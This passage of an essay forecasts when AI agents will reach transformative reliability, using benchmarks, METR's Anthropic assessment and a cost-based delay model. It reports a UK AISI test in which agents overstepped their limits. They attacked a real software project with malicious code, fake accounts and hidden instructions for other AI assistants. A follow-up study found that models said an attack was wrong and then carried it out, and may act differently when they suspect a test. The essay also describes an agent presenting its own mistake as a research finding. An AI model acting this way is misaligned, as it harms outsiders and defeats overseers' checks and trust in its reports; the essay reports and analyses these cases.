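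*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is just as large in everyday work at AI companies. Naam compared the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for real internal tasks with estimates on METR's scale for models of similar ability. The METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from how he derived those estimates, which he converted from a separate index of benchmark scores, and the companies' tasks and standards also differ from METR's. Still, a thirtyfold gap suggests that tidy, self-contained tasks overstate what agents can do in an office. This fits METR's finding that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does.

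### An attack during a safety test

A success rate also doesn't show what an agent does while failing or how it succeeds. A serious example occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was running agents on a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access on and the developers' safeguards against hacking off, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor.

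AISI reviewed 122 runs of the challenge. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that in ten of them an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. By Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

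In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer didn't accept the code, and AISI (2026) says nobody was harmed. A benchmark that recorded only whether the agent solved the challenge would have counted this run as an ordinary failure, or as a success if the attack had led to a solution.

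Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tried to find out why the attack happened. During the test, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. The researchers took the model's own summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue from there with a simulated internet. In separate runs, they instead asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

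After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This undermines an easy way of supervising agents, which is to ask the model whether its plan is acceptable. Mythos 5 gave the right answer and then did the opposite. Reading its reasoning would not have been a dependable check either. It often justified the attack with bad arguments, for example that a file of instructions for an AI assistant showed that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. The share of attacking runs that contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57% across the models tested.

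Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause real harm. One of the six was GPT-5.5, which the Princeton study also tested. That study found that recent models rarely commit serious violations, but its agents were rebooking flights, which gives an agent little reason or opportunity to attack anyone. The seventh model, the newer Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment, so it may behave differently in situations that don't look like a test.

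## What the perception record implies for forecasts of transformative AI agents

People use "transformative" for very different amounts of change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the word to electricity and the internet. Others reserve it for change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. By that standard, Andrej Karpathy expects little transformation. He told Patel that even human-level AI would leave economic growth at about 2% a year, its rate for the past two and a half centuries.

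Here, AI agents count as transformative once they do a large share of people's computer work without anyone checking each task, and the economy grows much faster as a result. They could do this by taking over one kind of work after another. The research group Epoch AI models this as a loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power gradually automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Alternatively, agents could take over AI research first and produce better agents that could do the remaining work. This route initially requires reliability in only one line of work, so long delays in most other jobs wouldn't rule it out.

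### The argument for a long delay

The case for expecting agents to repeat the history of self-driving cars has four premises:

1. Much valuable work needs several nines of reliability.
2. Each nine will take about as long as it took in driving.
3. Agents get their best scores on tasks with checkable answers, and most work isn't like that.
4. Organisations and laws change slowly even when the software works.

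Karpathy made a version of this argument in October 2025. People in the industry were calling 2025 the year of agents, and he replied that it would be "the decade of agents". His standard was an agent that you would hire in place of an employee or intern. He said agents weren't intelligent enough for that, couldn't operate a computer properly, and didn't remember what people told them. His ten-year estimate was an intuition ("It just feels like a decade to me") formed over about 15 years of watching other people's predictions fail, so it gives little reason to prefer ten years to five.

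The programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates the point when coding agents "got really good" to November 2025, a month after that interview. By March 2026 Karpathy was a heavy user of coding agents, according to a summary of his interview on *No Priors* (2026). His forecast could still be right, because he already used agents every day when he made it and was predicting when they could replace the person using them.

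Karpathy thinks mistakes in serious software can do at least as much harm as mistakes in driving. A single one can leak hundreds of millions of people's Social Security numbers, and he called the possible harm "almost unbounded". Patel added that a human driver makes a mistake about once in seven years, and that a coding agent, which writes code all day, would get through seven years' worth of work much sooner than that. But Karpathy also said that mistakes are less serious in many jobs, including casual programming, so the premise about nines is true of only some work.

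The premise about pace is weaker. Recent time-horizon trends imply 12 to 20 months per nine on software tasks, compared with the 20 to 30 months that Karpathy's recollection implies for Tesla. He argues that software engineering has more "surface area" than driving, which is only one of thousands of things people do. But he accepts that working with bits is "a million times easier" than with anything physical. Starting another copy of an agent also costs a company very little compared with adding a robotaxi, which requires a new car.

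The perception record gives only mixed support to the premise about institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities will. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. Mammography fits this view, but driverless cars mostly don't, since they took years to arrive even in Arizona, where there were few rules.

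### Checkable tasks and open-ended ones

Kapoor and colleagues also see "a growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. A plausible cause of the gap is that developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Newsroom America notes that this works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

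Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work. Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, started this in February 2026 by trying to automate his own job. AI failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test with five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research. Epoch grades each result against a list of what it would require from an employee, and a score of 100% means it would be happy to hand the task over to AI.

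In October, the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% means a failed task, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

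Three weeks later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%. In research, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

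These percentages measure the average share of requirements met, which can be much higher than the share of tasks completed. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% per requirement, it meets all ten 14% of the time, and it needs about 99% to complete nine tasks in ten. A model that averages 82% could therefore still fail nearly every task, but the number it completes could also rise quickly as that average improves.

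Epoch's selection of tasks also makes "none" sound worse than it is, because agents will always fail a test if the testers remove whatever agents can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has since partly automated that step.

The Remote Labor Index provides a larger sample, drawn from freelance work. It gives agents real projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. When the index was released, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a 15.8% success rate for Claude Fable 5 about eight months later. Most of these projects have no answer that a computer could check. Agents still fail most projects, but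 the rise is strong evidence that progress on open-ended work has not stalled.

### The argument against the analogy

The opposing case also has four premises, and each one names a way in which agents' work differs from driving.

In much programming, people can test software before they use it and undo changes afterwards. A programmer can run a faulty change on a private copy, see it fail and delete it, which no one can do with a car crash. But tests miss a lot, and some harm, such as the theft of a database, can't be undone. When METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks, its code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review.

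Agents can also check their work and try again. Suppose an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts, and a checker catches a share c of the failures and never rejects a good result. If the agent keeps trying until the checker approves, the share of approved results that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

If an agent succeeds on 60% of attempts and retries whenever a checker catches a failure, a checker that catches 20% of failures raises the success rate to just 65%. One that catches 80% raises it to 88%, and one that catches 99% raises it to 99.3%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, so they don't apply to tasks the agent can never do. The improvement depends mostly on whether the checker catches the kind of mistake the agent makes.

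Current models are not very good at checking their own work when the task is open-ended. In the freelance test, a second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it, with up to 24 hours of computing time per project. The Decoder notes that most projects still failed. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Checking helps most in mathematics and parts of programming, where a proof checker or a test suite can catch errors that the agent misses.

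The third premise is that one general model improves at many tasks at once. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and driving systems all needed separate teams, whereas a new language model is usually better than its predecessor at law, accounting and programming. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He says its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They may also be harder for a supervisor to notice. He also points out that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

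Karpathy's career supports this premise better than his forecast does. Years ago at OpenAI, he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. He now thinks the project was much too early, because the agent had no language model to build on and random clicking almost never earned a reward. Today's agents are built on language models. But an operator still needs to know how often an agent fails at each kind of work, and using a general model doesn't remove the need to measure that.

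The last premise is that AI companies can use agents in their own research without anyone's permission, and that research tolerates failure. A team can try a hundred ideas and keep the one that works. The other 99 use computing time but don't hurt anyone. A taxi company can't operate this way because its failures can injure people.

Some research failures are more harmful. GPT-6 Astra's text-budget mistake would have misled anyone who trusted its write-up, and a false result can waste months of later work. During a British government test, agents attacked a real software project, which shows that an experiment can also hurt people outside the company. Still, this premise has the most direct evidence, because an outside group has tried to measure how much agents speed up research at one company.

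### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, which measures time horizons, worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models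 are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was close to 1.3 or 3.

METR's staff also interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They are confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the staff tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

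Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. METR's only payment was free use of Anthropic's models.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if overall AI progress has doubled in pace, researchers' work has sped up by much more. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods are speeding up, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by roughly the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates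 that the work has sped up by a factor of 4 to 9, and perhaps 10 by now, since the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12.

This calculation magnifies any error in the first number. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's analysis of all developers, the same steps give a factor of about 3.

The assessment is also mostly about benchmarks, at least in its public part. An index of well-specified tasks can rise quickly while agents remain unreliable at everything else, as ImageNet scores did. Unlike the image classifiers of 2016, however, which did little to help researchers build better ones, Anthropic's models now do part of the work of improving Anthropic's models.

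Forecasters' recent mistakes about AI research have also been underestimates, unlike their mistakes about cars. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which counts both expected and observed progress. Based on METR's assessment, Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that threshold.

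### Four kinds of agent work

This table scores agents on the features that fit driving and radiology, using the same scale as before, with 2 meaning the longest expected delay. "Coding" means writing code changes that automatic tests and a person check before release, "AI research" means running experiments inside a company, and "customer service" includes small refunds.

| Feature | Coding | AI research | Customer service | Unsupervised control of money or infrastructure |
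| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open range of inputs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Less useful in a narrow domain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Many dependent steps | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| People adapt or exploit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Tail total** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Large or permanent loss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Errors hard to detect | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Can't safely stop or defer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Time pressure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
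| One fault hits every copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| People rarely fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Bar total** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| **Tail × bar** | 12 | 12 | 16 | 70 |

Driving scored 66 and content moderation 16. Based on these judgements, the history of driverless cars is a reasonable guide to agents that run a power grid or move a bank's money, but a poor guide to agents that write code for someone to review.

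The score for AI research is the least certain. Epoch AI divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current systems automate each one, so a single column combines very different kinds of work. A failed experiment usually does little harm, so the loss scores 0. But if the agent is helping to train its successor and passes on a harmful tendency, the loss could be enormous. A loss score of 2 would raise the product to 20, close to the 21 for chest X-rays.

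The same agent can also move from one column to another when its owner changes its permissions. A coding agent that can release its own changes to a live system controls infrastructure. *AI agents are joyriding through production environments* (Wagner, 2026) describes a survey in which companies let agents change live systems but couldn't trace what the agents did or stop them quickly. Palo Alto Networks, which ran the survey, sells security products and benefits from such findings. If the findings are even roughly right, some companies have deployed agents in the hardest column without the fallback that made driverless taxis possible.

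### A forecasting procedure

A forecast for "agents" in general mixes all these cases together. It is better to forecast one use at a time:

1. Name the milestone. In assistance, a person does the job and uses the agent's suggestions. In supervised work, the agent does the whole task and a person approves each result. In unsupervised work in a narrow domain, nobody checks each result, but the operator limits the tasks. In unsupervised work in general, the agent takes whatever an employee would.
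2. Set the tolerable failure rate from what a success gains and a failure costs.
3. Measure the present failure rate on a fair sample of that work.
4. Estimate the time each further nine will take.
5. Add the time needed to demonstrate the result. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 10% takes about 30 tasks in a row without a failure, and showing one below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000.
6. Add time for contracts, insurance, regulation and reorganisation.

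Many failed predictions about self-driving cars did not first define which milestone they were predicting. Tesla's supervised software, a Waymo taxi in Phoenix and a car that can drive itself anywhere are three different milestones, and nobody has reached the last.

Suppose a design agency wants to send agents' finished projects to clients without checking them, and each success saves $400 while each failure costs $4,000 in refunds and lost business. The agency breaks even if about 9% of projects fail. Fable 5's 15.8% success rate on freelance projects in July 2026 can serve as a rough estimate of the current success rate.

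Nines don't work well as a unit when most attempts fail. Going from 2.5% to 15.8% success is a big improvement, but a gain of only 0.06 nines. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) are more useful here. Once success is high, a tenfold rise in the odds is almost exactly one nine. In the freelance test, the odds rose from about 0.026 to 0.188, or 7.3 times, in eight months. At that pace, a tenfold rise takes about nine months.

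The agency needs odds of 9 to 1, which is 48 times the present figure, or 1.68 tenfold steps (log₁₀ 48). The total is

delay = steps × months per step + demonstration + institutions

The next table gives a range for each input. For months per step, 9 is the pace in the freelance test, 16 is the middle of the estimates from time horizons, and 30 is the slow end of the pace Karpathy recalled at Tesla. The range for the present success rate is the margin of error on about 240 projects. The ranges for demonstration and institutions are guesses. The last column shows the total delay when one input varies and the others stay at their middle values.

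| Input | Quick | Middle | Slow | Total delay in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tolerable failure rate | 20% | 10% | 1% | 35 to 58 |
| Present success rate | 20% | 15.8% | 11% | 39 to 44 |
| Months per tenfold step | 9 | 16 | 30 | 29 to 64 |
| Months to demonstrate | 1 | 2 | 6 | 40 to 45 |
| Months for institutions | 3 | 12 | 36 | 32 to 65 |

With every input at its middle value, the agency can start in December 2029, after a delay of 41 months from July 2026. The start date moves to October 2027 if every input is at the quick end, and to April 2037 if every input is at the slow end.

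The time per step affects the forecast date most, shifting it by 35 months, followed by institutions at 33 months. The present success rate has little effect, although it gets most of the attention when a new model comes out. The time per step also has the weakest evidence of any input. The estimate comes from two tests that used different models and supporting software, and the first had only about six successes. The remaining projects may also be harder than those agents have learned to do, as expected with a long tail.

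The agency could start much sooner if it kept a reviewer. Suppose checking a project costs $100 and catches 90% of failures, and the agency loses the $400 saving whenever someone has to redo the work. By the formula for review, the tolerable failure rate rises to about 39%:

(400 − 100) / (0.1 × 4,000 + 0.9 × 400) ≈ 0.39

At the middle pace, agents would reach that after 15 months, in October 2027, and the agency would need little extra time for demonstration or new contracts.

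For a task that needs higher reliability, the forecast depends mostly on the pace of improvement. If an agent that moves money started from the same 15.8% and needed to reach 99.999% reliability, it would have 5.7 steps to go. That would take a little over four years at nine months per step and more than 14 years at 30 months per step.

Faster AI research would shorten these delays, but a forecast can easily count the acceleration twice. The middle pace of 16 months per step already uses the recent doubling time for time horizons, which presumably reflects some of the speed-up that METR measured. If further acceleration cut each step to three months, the agency's total delay would fall from 41 months to 19, and demonstration and institutions would account for 14 of those months. Kapoor and colleagues would then be right about what mainly determines the agency's delay. An AI company using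 agents for its own research could skip most of those 14 months.
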